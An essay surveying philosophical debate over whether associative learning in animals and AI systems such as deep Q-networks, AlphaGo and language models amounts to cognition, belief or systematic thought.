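In 2011 Buckner argued that several recent models met psychologists' criteria for both association and cognition, and he traced the confusion to two meanings of "associative". Psychologists who call a *process* associative usually mean that it is not cognitive, while an associative *model* is one built from nodes that stand for stimuli and links between the nodes. The argument that cognition probably does not exist relies on the prediction that associative models will eventually explain all behaviour and the rule that association excludes cognition. The prediction is plausible only as a claim about models, but the rule is about processes, so the conclusion does not follow.

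Buckner compares a model to a black-and-white photograph, whose subject is not itself black and white. A model can likewise consist entirely of links even if the animal's mind does not. In 1987, for example, Shanks and Pearson rewrote the Rescorla–Wagner rule as a program of rules and symbols, the usual materials of a cognitive model. According to Buckner, such a change of notation doesn't affect what a model predicts about rats. The philosopher Mike Dacey takes a related position in *Rethinking associations in psychology* (2016), arguing that calling two thoughts associated means only that one tends to bring about the other, which leaves open what mechanism connects them and how complicated it is.

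Transitive inference illustrates the difficulty. One associative explanation of why animals prefer B to D is "value transfer", in which a stimulus gains value by appearing beside one that brings more reward. B gains value because it appears beside A, which always brings food. In 2003 Frank, Rudy and O'Reilly built a model on this principle, based on the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory. Their model combines the stimuli in each pair into a single representation and keeps updating the strength of each stimulus. Buckner points out that this effectively ranks the stimuli, which is what transitive inference requires. It is therefore unclear whether the model is an alternative to transitive inference or a description of how a brain performs it.

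Looking at how the model is built may not settle such cases, because the choice between links and rules may be only a difference in notation. Looking only at behaviour has a different problem. Buckner illustrates it with John Searle's story of a man who knows no Chinese but answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook. Searle thought the story counted against machine understanding in general, but Buckner prefers the philosopher Ned Block's more moderate lesson that it matters *how* a system produces its answers.

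Buckner also complains that tests become "unmoored" from the explanations they were designed to separate. Researchers used the five-symbol test because B and D had each brought food half the time, so an animal that tracked only those rates should have had no preference between them. Theorists then added value transfer, and the new model passed. Some people took this as evidence that transitive inference was never cognitive, but the test was only a way to rule out the older model. The new model might describe a cognitive process, or nothing that happens in any animal. To find out, Buckner would check whether it also predicts other things, such as response times and the effects of brain damage. Lind's model is harder to dismiss as an artificial fix, because there is independent evidence for conditioned reinforcement, including Cronin's work with pigeons.

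### What a quail learns by watching

Papineau and Heyes, in *Rational or associative?* (2006), doubt that associative and rational explanations can be distinguished at all. Their main example is a 1998 experiment by Akins and Zentall, in which Japanese quail watched another quail press a lever with its beak or its feet. Half of the observers saw the demonstrator get food for pressing, and the other half saw it get nothing. When their turn came, the birds that had seen the demonstrator get food tended to press the lever the same way it had. The others showed no sign of imitation.

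We would naturally say that the imitators wanted food and believed that an action such as pecking would bring it. Simple conditioning seems unable to explain what they did. An observer had neither pecked nor eaten, so instrumental conditioning had nothing to strengthen. Classical conditioning could link the sight of pecking with the sight of food, but that link is about another bird's behaviour and would not make the observer peck.

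Papineau and Heyes then find an associative explanation after all. Quail are sociable, so an observer has probably often eaten while other birds ate, and the sight of another bird eating may have become rewarding by conditioned reinforcement. If quail also have a slight tendency to copy what they see, an observer that felt an urge to peck would see the other bird eat just afterwards, and this rewarding sight would strengthen the urge.

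They propose an experiment to test this, which nobody had run at the time. Pecking would bring the demonstrator one food, and stepping would bring it another that was equally tasty but looked different. Before their own turn, the observers would eat their fill of one food. If watching had merely given them an urge to peck when they saw the lever, the meal should not affect how much they pecked. If they believed that pecking brought a particular food, the birds that were full of that food should peck less.

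Even this result would not rule out association, because a bird could associate each action with its outcome. Once it had eaten enough red food, its motivational system could suppress the action linked to that food. But it is hard to say how this bird differs from one that has a belief. Training has given it the information that pecking brings red food, and this information combines with what it perceives and wants to produce pecking, much as a belief and a desire would. Conditioning also has the biological purpose of producing this state when pecking brings red food. If so, some associations are more like the thought that a toucan is green than like the link between salt and pepper.

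Associative learners remain limited in what they can infer. A quail that has only linked the sight of pecking with the sight of food has useful information but cannot use it to decide what to do. Papineau and Heyes think the word "rational" would be useless if it applied only to animals that can put any piece of information to any use, since every animal's brain restricts the inferences it can draw. They would rather find out which inferences a particular animal can make, and by what mechanism.

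### Cognition as a cluster of properties

If the difference is one of flexibility, how much flexibility is enough? Buckner's *A Property Cluster Theory of Cognition* (2015) answers without strictly defining cognition. He treats cognition as a natural kind in the philosopher Richard Boyd's sense, meaning that its members share many properties because a common mechanism tends to produce them together, and no single property is essential. Buckner lists eight such properties, which he took from the tests that comparative psychologists use.

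| Kind of flexibility | What the learner can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Context-sensitivity | Respond differently to the same cue in different circumstances | Vervet monkeys that hear an eagle alarm run out of a treetop, but hide deeper if they are in a bush |
| Speed | Solve new problems quickly | Monkeys that had practised on a series of similar problems learned to use the first trial of a new one to work out the answer |
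| Class formation | Sort things by a firm boundary, not by overall resemblance | Pigeons that had seen many triangles responded much less as soon as a shape lacked a triangle's core features |
| Abstract learning | Learn relations that do not depend on particular objects | A chimpanzee, Sarah, judged whether two pairs of objects were related in the same way |
| Multi-modality | Combine information from several senses | Horses looked longer when one horse walked out of sight and a different horse's call came from there |
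| Inhibition | Stop a habit when circumstances change | In a proposed test, a cat's food bowl recedes as the cat approaches, and the cat must learn to stop approaching |
| Monotonic integration | Put things in order along a scale | Animals choose faster between items far apart in a series, such as A and E, than between B and D |
| Expectation | Notice violations of complex regularities | Rooks looked longer at pictures of an object floating above a platform |

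Having one or two of these properties is not enough. A rat can learn very quickly to avoid a flavour that made it ill, for example, but this kind of learning works only for a narrow range of cues, and the rat cannot quickly suppress the aversion. Buckner therefore does not count this kind of learning as cognition.

He applies the theory to backward blocking, which reverses the order of Kamin's experiment. A reward first follows a light and a sound together, and then follows the light alone. Animals then respond less to the sound, as if they had worked out that the light had been responsible for the reward. The Rescorla–Wagner rule cannot reproduce this because it only changes the associative strength of stimuli that are present, and the sound is absent from the second stage.

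Many psychologists took backward blocking as a sign of causal reasoning, until theorists built associative models that could produce it. Experimenters then found that animals also managed a harder version with three cues, in which the critical two never appeared together. The extended comparator hypothesis, an associative model, could reproduce that result too. In this model, the response to a cue depends on how its associations compare with those of other cues that accompanied the reward in the past.

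Buckner argues that a model is only a partial sketch of what happens in an animal, so a successful associative model does not by itself prove the associationist right. If the mechanism that makes these comparisons also gives the animal most of the other kinds of flexibility, then the model describes a cognitive process at a lower level. If the mechanism can do little else, the associationist has a deflationary explanation, one that accounts for the behaviour without the capacity it seemed to show. This distinction is useful because experiments could decide between the two possibilities.

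But the theory depends on the eight properties occurring together, and Buckner admits that there is little direct evidence that they do, because most research groups specialise in one or two kinds of test. He relies instead on neuroscience. In 2011 he suggested that the hippocampus and the regions around it might be what cognitive processes have in common, since they are involved in mental maps, memory for events and transitive inference, and birds have a corresponding structure. In the later paper he adds a second possibility, based on networks distributed across the brain. If neither is right, the list may be only a record of what has impressed psychologists.

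The theory's implications for machines are also unclear. A language model has no hippocampus, so if the shared mechanism has to be a piece of anatomy, the model could have all eight properties and still fall outside the kind. A machine could qualify if a more abstract description of the mechanism is enough.

### "Just" predicting the next word

A common argument against the view that language models think is that a model is "just" something, such as a statistical algorithm or an elaborate autocomplete. Critics call this kind of argument "justaism". Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025) respond to two versions of it in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*.

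In one version, a language model is just a next-token predictor, a token being a word or a piece of one. Hussain and colleagues reply that by the same reasoning people are "just next-child producers", since evolution selected their ancestors for leaving descendants. A simple objective can produce a complicated system. For instance, learning something about what writers were trying to achieve could help a model predict their text. The comparison is imperfect, as Hussain and colleagues acknowledge, because our ancestors had to compete for resources and their environment may have been richer than a collection of text. But some leading theories also treat prediction as the brain's basic task, and few people conclude from them that humans cannot think. The description "next-token predictor" is also out of date, because developers now train models further on human feedback and on automatic checks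 of their answers.

In the other version, a language model is just a machine. Defining cognition as human would exclude machines, but it would also exclude every other animal. A more reasonable critic might only ask for strong evidence, on the grounds that people are too ready to see thought in machines, as they did in the 1960s with the simple chatbot ELIZA. Hussain and colleagues accept this warning but think people are also biased in the other direction and tend to regard their own minds as exceptional.

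They do not argue that language models have cognition, and their reply does not imply it. Nor does the general argument about levels, which Shevlin (2026), in *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, takes from the vision scientist David Marr. Marr held that one can describe an information-processing system by its purpose, the procedure it follows and the physical parts that carry out the procedure. People sense temperature, for example, to tell whether their surroundings are too hot or too cold. They do it by comparing signals from warm-sensitive and cold-sensitive detectors, and nerves in the skin carry those signals to the brain. These descriptions are compatible, and none of them makes it false that the person feels cold. Likewise, a complete account of a language model's arithmetic would leave open whether the model has beliefs. But Marr's levels apply just as well to a thermostat, so having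 several levels of description is no evidence that one of them is psychological.

### Belief without consciousness

Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever make a much bolder case in *Going Whole Hog* (2025), arguing that advanced language models understand, believe, want and intend. They start from everyday observations, such as that language models answer questions and make suggestions, and argue that these are literally true. They then argue that answering a question implies knowing things, knowing implies believing, and acting implies having intentions. They do not extend their conclusion to consciousness.

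In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) defend a more cautious position, which they call "modest inflationism". An inflationist, in their terms, accepts at least some attributions of mental states to language models. They start from the fact that people readily describe chatbots as believing and wanting things. If you had exchanged letters with someone for years and found them coherent and interested, you would conclude that they had a mind without seeing them. Grzankowski and colleagues think we should conclude the same about a machine that wrote the same letters, at least until there is evidence against it. They consider two kinds of evidence: that a model fails on varied versions of a task, and that its training explains its behaviour. They conclude that neither rules out mental states altogether.

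This almost reverses the burden of proof in Standard Practice. A comparative psychologist might object that human-like sentences should count as evidence by default least of all in language models, because these models learned from human writing.

Grzankowski and colleagues limit the claim by distinguishing more demanding mental states from less demanding ones. They take from Fodor an account of belief on which someone believes that it is raining if they have an internal representation with that content and it plays the usual role of a belief in producing behaviour. This account doesn't require the believer to feel anything. Human belief may involve more, so they call the minimal state "F-belief" and argue that a language model that had it would have a real, though minimal, mental state.

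One might object that this makes the claim trivial, because almost anything has beliefs if belief is defined thinly enough. Defenders of F-belief answer that the term picks out a real kind of state with a particular function, rather than being an arbitrary definition. That seems right, but whether a given model has F-beliefs then depends on what its internal states represent and do. Conversation alone can suggest that a model has them but cannot establish it.

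Consciousness requires more. A conscious system has experiences, such as pain or joy, and many theorists think this takes a highly integrated mind with emotions and self-awareness. A language model's testimony is little help in deciding whether it is conscious, because it learned from text full of people describing their experiences and would probably produce similar descriptions whether or not it had any. Shevlin, also one of Grzankowski's co-authors, gives an example of how unreliable such testimony can be. When Anthropic had its model Claude run a vending machine, Claude said it would deliver products in person wearing "a blue blazer and a red tie".

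Shevlin draws a similar line between "shallow" and "deep" mental concepts. Our concept of imagery is deep because it depends on how the mind does a task. Some people report no mental imagery but can do tasks that most people do with it, such as rotating an object in the mind, and we say that they manage without imagery, not that they have an unusual kind of it. Pain and nausea are probably deep too, which makes them poor candidates for states to attribute to language models. Belief is shallower, since we usually attribute it from stable patterns of behaviour. For example, if a friend avoids meat and campaigns against farming, we conclude that they think eating animals is wrong.

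Shevlin compares three views of language models, which treat them as mindless machines, mere roleplayers or minimal cognitive agents. The roleplay view draws on work by Murray Shanahan and colleagues, who suggest treating a chatbot's beliefs and desires somewhat like those of a fictional character. This explains why a chatbot might claim to own a blazer. But a character in a play behaves coherently because an actor or author with real intentions makes it do so. If nobody is playing the chatbot's part, it is less clear why we can predict its behavior so well by attributing beliefs and goals to it.

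A defender of roleplay could say that the chatbot combines patterns from text written by people with minds. Shevlin finds this convincing for early models, which drifted from one voice to another, but less so for current ones, which keep a consistent character while searching the web and responding to new information. He takes this consistency as a reason to consider the third option, that language models have beliefs, desires and intentions but perhaps little else. Further training could also have made the patterns more consistent, so the reason is not decisive.

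### Would Lind's model count?

Lind's model is a useful test of whether anything still fails to count as cognitive on this view, because the model is simple and its workings are completely known. The answer depends on which criterion for cognition is used.

| Criterion | Does Lind's model meet it? |
|---|---|
| It consists of rules and propositions | No, it consists of values and equations that update them |
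| It passes an accepted test of planning | Yes, roughly as well as the ravens |
| It has information about which outcome an action brings | No, only about how valuable the action is |
| It has most of Buckner's eight kinds of flexibility | No |
| It has F-beliefs | Doubtful, since one number does the work of both a belief and a desire |

The experiment that Papineau and Heyes proposed for quail would show how this model differs from an animal with beliefs. Suppose that a simulated raven has learned to take the stone and then eats so much that the food in the apparatus is worth nothing to it. The value it gives to taking the stone stays as high as before, because the model changes a value only when the raven acts and sees what follows. The raven therefore keeps collecting stones, and stops only after repeatedly getting food that is worth nothing to it. An animal that took the stone because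 it wanted the food and believed the stone would get it could stop at once.

Buckner's list predates Lind's simulations but is easy to apply to them. The model generates expectations and corrects them, and its values put objects in a kind of order, so it arguably has rudimentary forms of two of the eight properties. As Lind set it up, however, it learns gradually, has no grasp of abstract relations and cannot quickly abandon a habit. It is therefore not cognitive by Buckner's standard, and neither is conditioning in a sea slug.

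If Lind's model passes the spoon test and is not cognitive, then passing the spoon test does not show cognition, as the first view holds. Supporters of the second view can still argue that a raven with many other kinds of flexibility might plan *by* learning values, but the evidence would have to come mainly from the raven's other abilities.

### Too many believers?

The boundary is much harder to draw if behaviour is the only criterion. In *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*, DeVita (2026) objects to interpretivism, the view that a system has a belief if attributing that belief makes sense of its behaviour and helps to predict it. The philosopher Daniel Dennett is its best-known defender. By this standard, the chess computer Deep Blue knows how to play chess and a robot vacuum cleaner wants to clean the floor. DeVita thinks such descriptions can predict behaviour well and still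 be false, and that words like "know" and "want" suggest a human or animal psychology that the machine may not have.

He also questions the starting point of modest inflationism. Humans probably evolved the ability to read minds by dealing with creatures that had similar nervous systems, so the ability may be misfiring when a chatbot triggers it.

Modest inflationists can accept much of this, because they allow that evidence may overturn an everyday attribution and do not claim that a machine's beliefs are like a person's. In reply to the example of the chess computer, Shevlin also argues that its "beliefs" concern only chess, whereas a language model has belief-like states about almost any subject and can combine them. Shevlin further replies that belief may vary by degree along several dimensions, such as how far a state responds to evidence, how freely it combines with other information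 and how much emotion it carries.

Human beliefs already vary in these ways. People with Capgras delusion are convinced that an impostor has replaced a close relative, but they often don't ask the obvious questions that follow from this, such as where the real relative has gone. On this approach, a vacuum cleaner would score close to zero on every dimension, and a language model would score high on some and low on others. The drawback is that there may be no definite point at which belief begins.

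The philosopher David Chalmers suggests another solution, saying that language models have "quasi-beliefs". These explain behaviour as beliefs do, but the term leaves open whether they are genuine beliefs. DeVita objects that such explanations are psychological in name only and could leave out whatever is distinctive about a machine's own states.

DeVita would rather describe a model's states with "cognitive graphs" than with psychological words. In a "K-state", his counterpart to knowledge, the system looks up a query in a store of information and returns the correct answer. A "B-state", the counterpart to belief, adds a degree of certainty between 0 and 1, and a "D-state", the counterpart to desire, ranks the possible answers by how well they serve a goal. These terms avoid implying that a model has human psychology. But a library catalogue that returns the right shelf number also seems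 to fit the description of a K-state, so the scheme is no more selective than the one it replaces. To distinguish a language model from the catalogue, DeVita would have to say what else each can do with the information it holds.

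## Third view: modern learning systems are more than associative

The first two views both assume that the learner that passes the test is associative. This is plainly true of Lind's simulated ravens, but supporters of the third view think it is false, or at least misleading, when the learner is a large neural network.

A learner can be associative in two ways. Its *learning rule* may be associative, meaning that feedback gradually strengthens or weakens connections inside it. Or the *process it has learned* may be associative, meaning that it responds to a situation by following links that experience has strengthened. A pupil might learn long division from a teacher who says only "right" or "wrong". The feedback changes the pupil gradually, much as it changed Thorndike's cats. But if the pupil can eventually divide any two numbers, the pupil has learned a procedure, because links between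 particular problems and particular answers would not explain this ability.

A deflationary explanation works only if the learned process is itself associative. A raven is not planning if it picks up a stone only because stones have become valuable to it. But a system that compares possible futures is planning, even if it learned to do so from feedback.

### From one trial to a whole game

The Rescorla–Wagner rule corrects an expectation when the outcome arrives. In backgammon or chess the outcome is a win or a loss after dozens of moves, and it gives no sign of which moves were good. Temporal-difference learning gets around this by correcting each prediction against the next one. It uses the rule by which Lind's ravens learned the value of the apparatus, with an added factor, γ:

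Δw(S) = α × [u(S′) + γ × w(S′) − w(S)]

Here w(S) is the value of a position, u(S′) is any reward that comes with the next position, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. Suppose a backgammon program estimates its chance of winning at 60% and, one move later, at 70%. Nobody has won yet, but the 10-point rise counts as a prediction error. With a learning rate of 0.1 and γ set to 1, the program raises its estimate for the earlier position to 61%.

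Lind's model is therefore a small temporal-difference learner with γ fixed at 1. It is associative in both senses, because it corrects its values gradually and uses them only to favour the behaviour with the highest value.

### Deep Q-networks

In 2013 researchers at the AI company DeepMind used temporal-difference learning to train a deep neural network, one with several layers of simple units, to play Atari video games. Lind's ravens had a separate value for each pairing of a stimulus and a behaviour. A video game has far too many possible screens for that, and most of them never occur twice. A deep Q-network instead calculates a value, Q, for each possible action from the pixels on the screen. After acting, it corrects itself according to this error:

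reward + γ × (highest Q on the next screen) − (Q of the action taken)

An algorithm called backpropagation works out how a small change in each of the network's connection weights would affect the error. Gradient descent then moves every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. The Rescorla–Wagner rule is a simple case of gradient descent. If the error is ½(λ − ΣV)², gradient descent changes V for each stimulus present by α × (λ − ΣV), which is the Rescorla–Wagner formula.

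The extra layers let the network develop intermediate representations. Suppose food follows a light or a tone alone, but never the two together. A learner with one number per stimulus cannot learn this, because if the light and the tone each predict food, the pair must predict even more. A network can develop a unit that is active only when the light and tone come together. If the light and the tone each have a weight of 1 and this unit has a weight of −2, the three weights sum to zero when the pair appears, so the network predicts no food. Psychologists could get the Rescorla–Wagner rule to learn this by adding "light with tone" as an extra stimulus, but they would have to know beforehand which combinations matter, whereas the network learns that from its errors.

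A deflationist can still say that a deep Q-network only associates screens with actions, although it does so through features it has learned. It does not work out what will happen next. If an action stopped earning points, the network would keep choosing it until enough errors had lowered its estimated value, just as Lind's raven would keep collecting stones after a large meal.

### AlphaGo and looking ahead

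DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, is one of Lind's examples of what associative learning can achieve. It learned from records of human games and then from games against itself. One of its networks identifies promising moves, and another estimates the chance of winning from a given position.

AlphaGo also searches, using a procedure called Monte Carlo tree search. It uses the rules of Go to work out where a suggested move would lead, how the opponent might reply and what could follow, and it evaluates the positions it reaches. It repeats this many times, concentrating on the lines that look best, and then plays the move it has explored most. It therefore compares the results of moves that nobody has made, which Lind's own model cannot do.

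This weakens Lind's comparison between ravens and game-playing programs, because the programs that beat human masters combined associative learning with search. It doesn't affect his raven simulations, which involve no search.

AlphaGo is also poor evidence that associative learning can *produce* planning, because programmers wrote the search procedure. The network and the search were more closely connected in AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 version trained without human games. Its network still learned by gradual correction, but it was learning to predict which moves the search would favour. Part of the error it corrected was therefore the difference between its own quick judgement and the result of planning ahead.

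### Language models

A language model's training begins with something close to classical conditioning. The model predicts the next token of a text, and gradient descent adjusts its weights according to how far the prediction was from the actual token. The resulting abilities are much harder to describe as association.

Most language models are transformers, a type of network that relies on a mechanism called attention. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, illustrate it with the sentence "The student chose the class because it was easy", where the model has to connect "it" with "class". Attention gives each earlier word a score for its relevance to "it", and turns the scores into shares:

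share of a word = exp(its score) / Σ exp(score of each word)

This has the same form as the rule Lind used to turn values into choices. With only three words, scores of 3 for "class", 1 for "student" and 0 for "chose" give shares of about 84%, 11% and 4%. The model then mixes information from the three words into its representation of "it" in those proportions.

In a simple associative network, the strength of a link depends on past experience and stays the same whatever the input. In a transformer, training fixes how the model calculates relevance, but the words of the sentence determine where information goes. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (Griffiths, Lake and colleagues, 2025) compares this with how a computer looks up an address in memory, a basic operation of symbolic computing.

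Language models can also learn within a prompt. Given a few examples of an invented rule, a model can often apply the rule to a new case, although none of its weights change, so this kind of learning is not the gradual strengthening of connections. The model may merely have recognised a pattern from its training, which is plausible for familiar rules but less plausible for strange ones.

Further training by reinforcement follows something like Thorndike's Law of Effect, because the model becomes more likely to produce the kinds of answer that developers reward. Models trained this way often write out their reasoning before they answer. Each written step becomes part of the input for the next, so a model can try one approach, write that the approach failed, and try another. Nobody programmed these steps the way DeepMind programmed AlphaGo's search.

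The additions therefore have different origins, which affects what each system can show about associative learning.

| System | Learns by gradual correction? | What it adds | Origin of the addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Q-network | Yes | Intermediate representations | Training |
| AlphaGo | Yes | Search through possible moves | Programmers |
| Language model | Yes | Attention | Programmers built the mechanism, and training determines how the model uses it |
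| Language model | Yes | Learning within a prompt, written reasoning | Mostly training |

### Rothschild's new associationism

In *The New Associationism* (2026), the philosopher Daniel Rothschild asks what we would learn about human learning if today's AI turned out to be a useful model of it. He thinks the common element in modern learning systems supports a limited form of associationism. His answer centres on supervised learning, in which a learner typically receives labelled examples, such as photographs marked "cat" or "non-cat", and adjusts itself until its guesses match the labels.

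Animals rarely get labelled examples, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, has said that supervised learning does not happen in nature. Rothschild replies that labels do not have to come from a teacher, because a learner can often construct them from experience. For a language model, the label is the next token. For an image generator, programmers add random noise to pictures, and the noise is the label the network learns to predict. The trained network can then start from pure noise and remove a little at a time until a new picture appears. Temporal-difference learning takes more ingenuity because it uses later estimates as labels for earlier ones.

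Brains may do something similar. According to one influential theory, the brain constantly predicts its sensory input, so each new input serves as a label for the previous prediction. Dopamine signals in the mammalian brain also track errors in predicted reward, much as temporal-difference learning does.

Rothschild concedes that one could describe almost any learning problem as supervised in some trivial sense. He finds it significant that so many problems turned out to be solvable in this form, though he doesn't think they all are. His counterexample is that general-purpose networks do not recover Newton's laws from observations of objects that obey them unless researchers give the networks specially designed help.

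He thinks this success vindicates the associationists' beliefs that the same basic kind of learning operates across very different domains and that it works gradually, by correcting errors. The success also undermines what used to be a major argument against associationism, that association is too weak. As late as 2002, the philosopher Peter Carruthers wrote that there were "principled reasons" why neural networks could not explain structured thinking or learning from a single example.

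The uniformity of deep learning is open to question. Rothschild contrasts it with Bayesian theories, which treat all learning as updating probabilities but need a different set of hypotheses for each domain. Yet deep learning also needed a different target for each of his examples, and often a different kind of network. The rule for changing the weights is much the same in all of them, though, and this is the part that resembles what Thorndike and Skinner claimed.

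Rothschild sets three limits to the vindication of associationism. First, slow, associative training can produce a system that then acts quickly and flexibly, and he says that what the training produces "is not itself associative". Second, the successes depend on structures that associationists never imagined, such as attention, or convolutional networks that process every small area of an image in the same way. Third, twentieth-century psychologists usually recognised two types of associative learning, classical and operant, and the training of an image generator fits neither.

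The third limit is that the success of AI does not prove empiricism, the view that knowledge comes from experience. A learning mechanism that works in every domain could still operate alongside inborn biases about number, space or other minds. But AI's success does weaken the old argument that much knowledge must be inborn because nobody can explain how we could learn it.

If Rothschild is right, a language model that passes a test of reasoning does not discredit the test, because the model is not purely associative. But his main reason for denying that trained models are associative is that their behaviour looks more like reasoning than like conditioning. A deflationist who doubts that such behaviour shows reasoning will want evidence about the process that produces it.

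### The objection from systematic thought

In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that neural networks were associative in both senses. They acknowledged that networks had better learning rules than older associationist theories, but thought that the networks still only modelled statistical regularities. They also argued that a trained network *reasons* by association. A network that has learned to move from "A and B" to "A" does so because the unit for "A and B" has a strong connection to the unit for "A". A conventional program can instead apply a rule to any sentence of the form "X and Y", including ones it has never encountered.

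Fodor and Pylyshyn's main argument is that thought is systematic. Anyone who can understand "John loves the girl" can also understand "the girl loves John". This would be puzzling if people learned a language the way they memorise a phrase book, because they could learn any one phrase without the others. It makes sense if the two sentences, and the thoughts they express, consist of the same parts in a different arrangement. Fodor and Pylyshyn expected most animals to be systematic too. They thought it would be very odd if an animal could learn to choose the picture where the square is larger than the triangle, but could never learn to choose the one where the triangle is larger than the square.

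They concluded that networks face a dilemma. If a network lacks representations with parts, it cannot explain systematic thought and amounts to what *Connectionism and the language of thought*, a reply to them, calls "mere associationism". If it has such representations, it only shows how hardware might carry out the symbolic processes that psychologists already believed in. The second possibility would disappoint anyone who hoped networks would replace symbolic theories of the mind, but it fits the third view, because a network that had learned to manipulate symbols would have learned something that was not associative.

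A network that happened to handle every sentence correctly would still not answer Fodor and Pylyshyn's objection as they intended it. In *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026) imagine a language with only four sentences, each saying that one of two things stands in some relation to itself or to the other. A mind could store the sentences as a list. But if every mind that speaks this language has all four, the list does not explain why, whereas a theory on which the sentences share parts does. The challenge is therefore to say what *guarantees* systematic behaviour, and an associative rule does not seem to guarantee it.

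### A language of thought without the systematicity argument

Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum, in *The Best Game in Town*, defend Fodor and Pylyshyn's conclusion about the mind while largely setting aside the argument from systematicity. They argue that much of human and animal thought takes place in a "language of thought", and they list six properties that tend to occur together in such a language:

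- separate parts, so that a mind can lose an object's colour while keeping its shape
- roles that stay the same whatever fills them, as "the one who loves" does in "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John"
- a structure that applies a predicate to a subject, as in "John smokes"
- logical operators such as "not" and "or"
- availability for many kinds of inference
- abstract content, such as the idea of a bottle of no particular shape

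Some of their evidence comes from perception experiments in which people keep track of several moving objects. People can forget an object's colour without losing track of the object, and they sometimes attach a feature of one object to another. This suggests that the mind stores objects and features separately and can recombine them. In another experiment, people learned invented words such as "wudsy", which might mean the tallest object that is either blue or green. Computer models with built-in logical operators matched people's learning more closely than models that relied on resemblance to earlier examples.

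In a third study, French adults, French kindergartners and Himba adults without formal schooling picked out the odd shape from a group. A model that described shapes by a list of geometric properties matched their performance better than several deep networks did.

These findings make it less likely that human thought is entirely associative, but they are much weaker evidence about what a network can learn. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues allow that newer architectures or training methods might match the symbolic models, and claim only that the language of thought remains a fruitful theory. The networks in the study of shapes were also image-processing systems rather than language models.

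### Can networks recombine what they have learned?

Researchers test networks for systematicity by training them on some combinations of familiar elements and testing them on others. Millière and Buckner report that standard transformers do almost perfectly when the test puts known words into familiar grammatical structures. In earlier studies, transformers did very badly when the test required new structures, such as more deeply nested phrases. Researchers later traced some of these failures to accidental features of the tests. Removing those features improved performance considerably.

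In the best-known positive result, published in 2023, Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni trained a transformer on a long series of puzzles, each in a different miniature language. In one language, "dax" might mean a red disc and "dax blicket" three red discs. A learner that knows what "kiki" means should be able to work out "kiki blicket". Memorising the words doesn't help, because their meanings change from puzzle to puzzle. Lake and Baroni reported that their network was as systematic as people on this task, and said that they had met Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge.

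Goodale and Mascarenhas retested the version of the network that Lake and Baroni had described as perfectly systematic. They generated 100 new test phrases in the same type of language and tried each with every assignment of words to colours. The network was always right on 51 phrases, always wrong on 25 and inconsistent on the other 24. Its success also depended on details that should be irrelevant. With the examples in a fixed order, it got one phrase right 62% of the time when the new colour was green and 16% of the time when it was yellow.

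The most revealing errors involved repetition. In training, the network had seen rules whose outputs were two to eight discs long. It could learn a new word that meant "repeat three times", but not one that meant "repeat nine times" or even "repeat once". When Goodale and Mascarenhas trained a new network without any rules with four-disc outputs, it could not reliably handle that length.

The 51 perfect scores are hard to explain by stored links between particular words and particular colours. But a learner that had grasped the general idea of repeating something *n* times should be able to repeat it nine times, so the network appears to have learned something between a set of links and a general rule. Goodale and Mascarenhas strongly suspect that people would do better on the new phrases, but did not test this. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (2025) concludes that networks still lack human-like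 systematicity.

Learning systems seem to handle new combinations much better when their training is more varied. *Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration* (2025) describes a robot that learned to follow three-word commands from a third of the possible combinations. It succeeded on 85.1% of the commands it had not practised when the vocabulary had six verbs, six adjectives and five nouns, but on only 29% when it had four verbs, four adjectives and three nouns. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) reports a similar result in image recognition. Networks trained with little variety lost between 27% and 95% of their accuracy on new combinations. Training on a wider range of concepts helped, but adding more images of the same kind was not enough to fix the problem.

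So a network can become more systematic through experience, which supports the third view. But this doesn't answer Fodor and Pylyshyn, who asked why minds are *always* systematic.

Griffiths and colleagues, who include Lake, respond that people are not perfectly systematic either. For example, both people and language models are less accurate at judging an argument's logic when its conclusion conflicts with common knowledge. Griffiths and colleagues still see a gap between networks and people, but a smaller one than ever. They suggest that symbolic theories describe the problems a mind has to solve, while networks better explain how it solves them. They also point out that language models learn from trillions of words, whereas a person needs perhaps 10 to 100 million. Even if the two end up with similar abilities, they may acquire them differently.

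In *Philosophy of Cognitive Science In the Age of Deep Learning*, Millière (2024) looks for a position between the two sides of the dilemma. Studies of the internal workings of transformers suggest that they can represent a role separately from whatever fills it, but only to a degree. Such a network would have representations with real parts without being a conventional symbol system, which might explain why it behaves largely systematically but sometimes fails in odd places.

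### Buckner's moderate empiricism

The psychologist Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of deep learning, treats cognition as the product of four things: algorithms, formats for representing information, innate knowledge and experience. On his reading, an empiricist assumes that a learner has no such formats or innate knowledge, allows it only a minimal algorithm for adjusting weights, and leaves the rest to experience. Such a learner is close to the purely associative one that a deflationist has in mind.

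Buckner (2023) argues in *From Deep Learning to Rational Machines* that hardly any empiricist has believed in a mind without innate faculties, which would be unable to learn anything. John Locke and David Hume denied that we are born with *ideas*, but assumed that we are born with faculties such as memory, imagination and attention. Fodor and Pylyshyn accused Hume of "cheating" when he appealed to imagination because, in their view, an associationist had no right to it. Buckner replies that Hume never promised to do without it.

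Buckner holds that the mind derives its simple concepts from experience by applying general-purpose transformations to what the senses provide. A memory that can store any experience is general-purpose, whereas a frog's mechanism for catching flies is special-purpose because it responds to one kind of stimulus with one kind of movement. He thinks the best way to build a rational machine is to combine several general-purpose modules, each performing the role of a traditional faculty, without programming in any concepts. Together, these modules are far more powerful than classical and operant conditioning, but everything the system knows about the world still comes from experience.

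AlphaGo's successors illustrate how this view differs from the views on either side. Marcus objected that they were not blank slates, since they relied on tree search and their designers had adjusted some features of the network to suit Go. Buckner finds the adjustments for Go more suspect than the search, which is compatible with his empiricism if the same procedure would work in many other domains.

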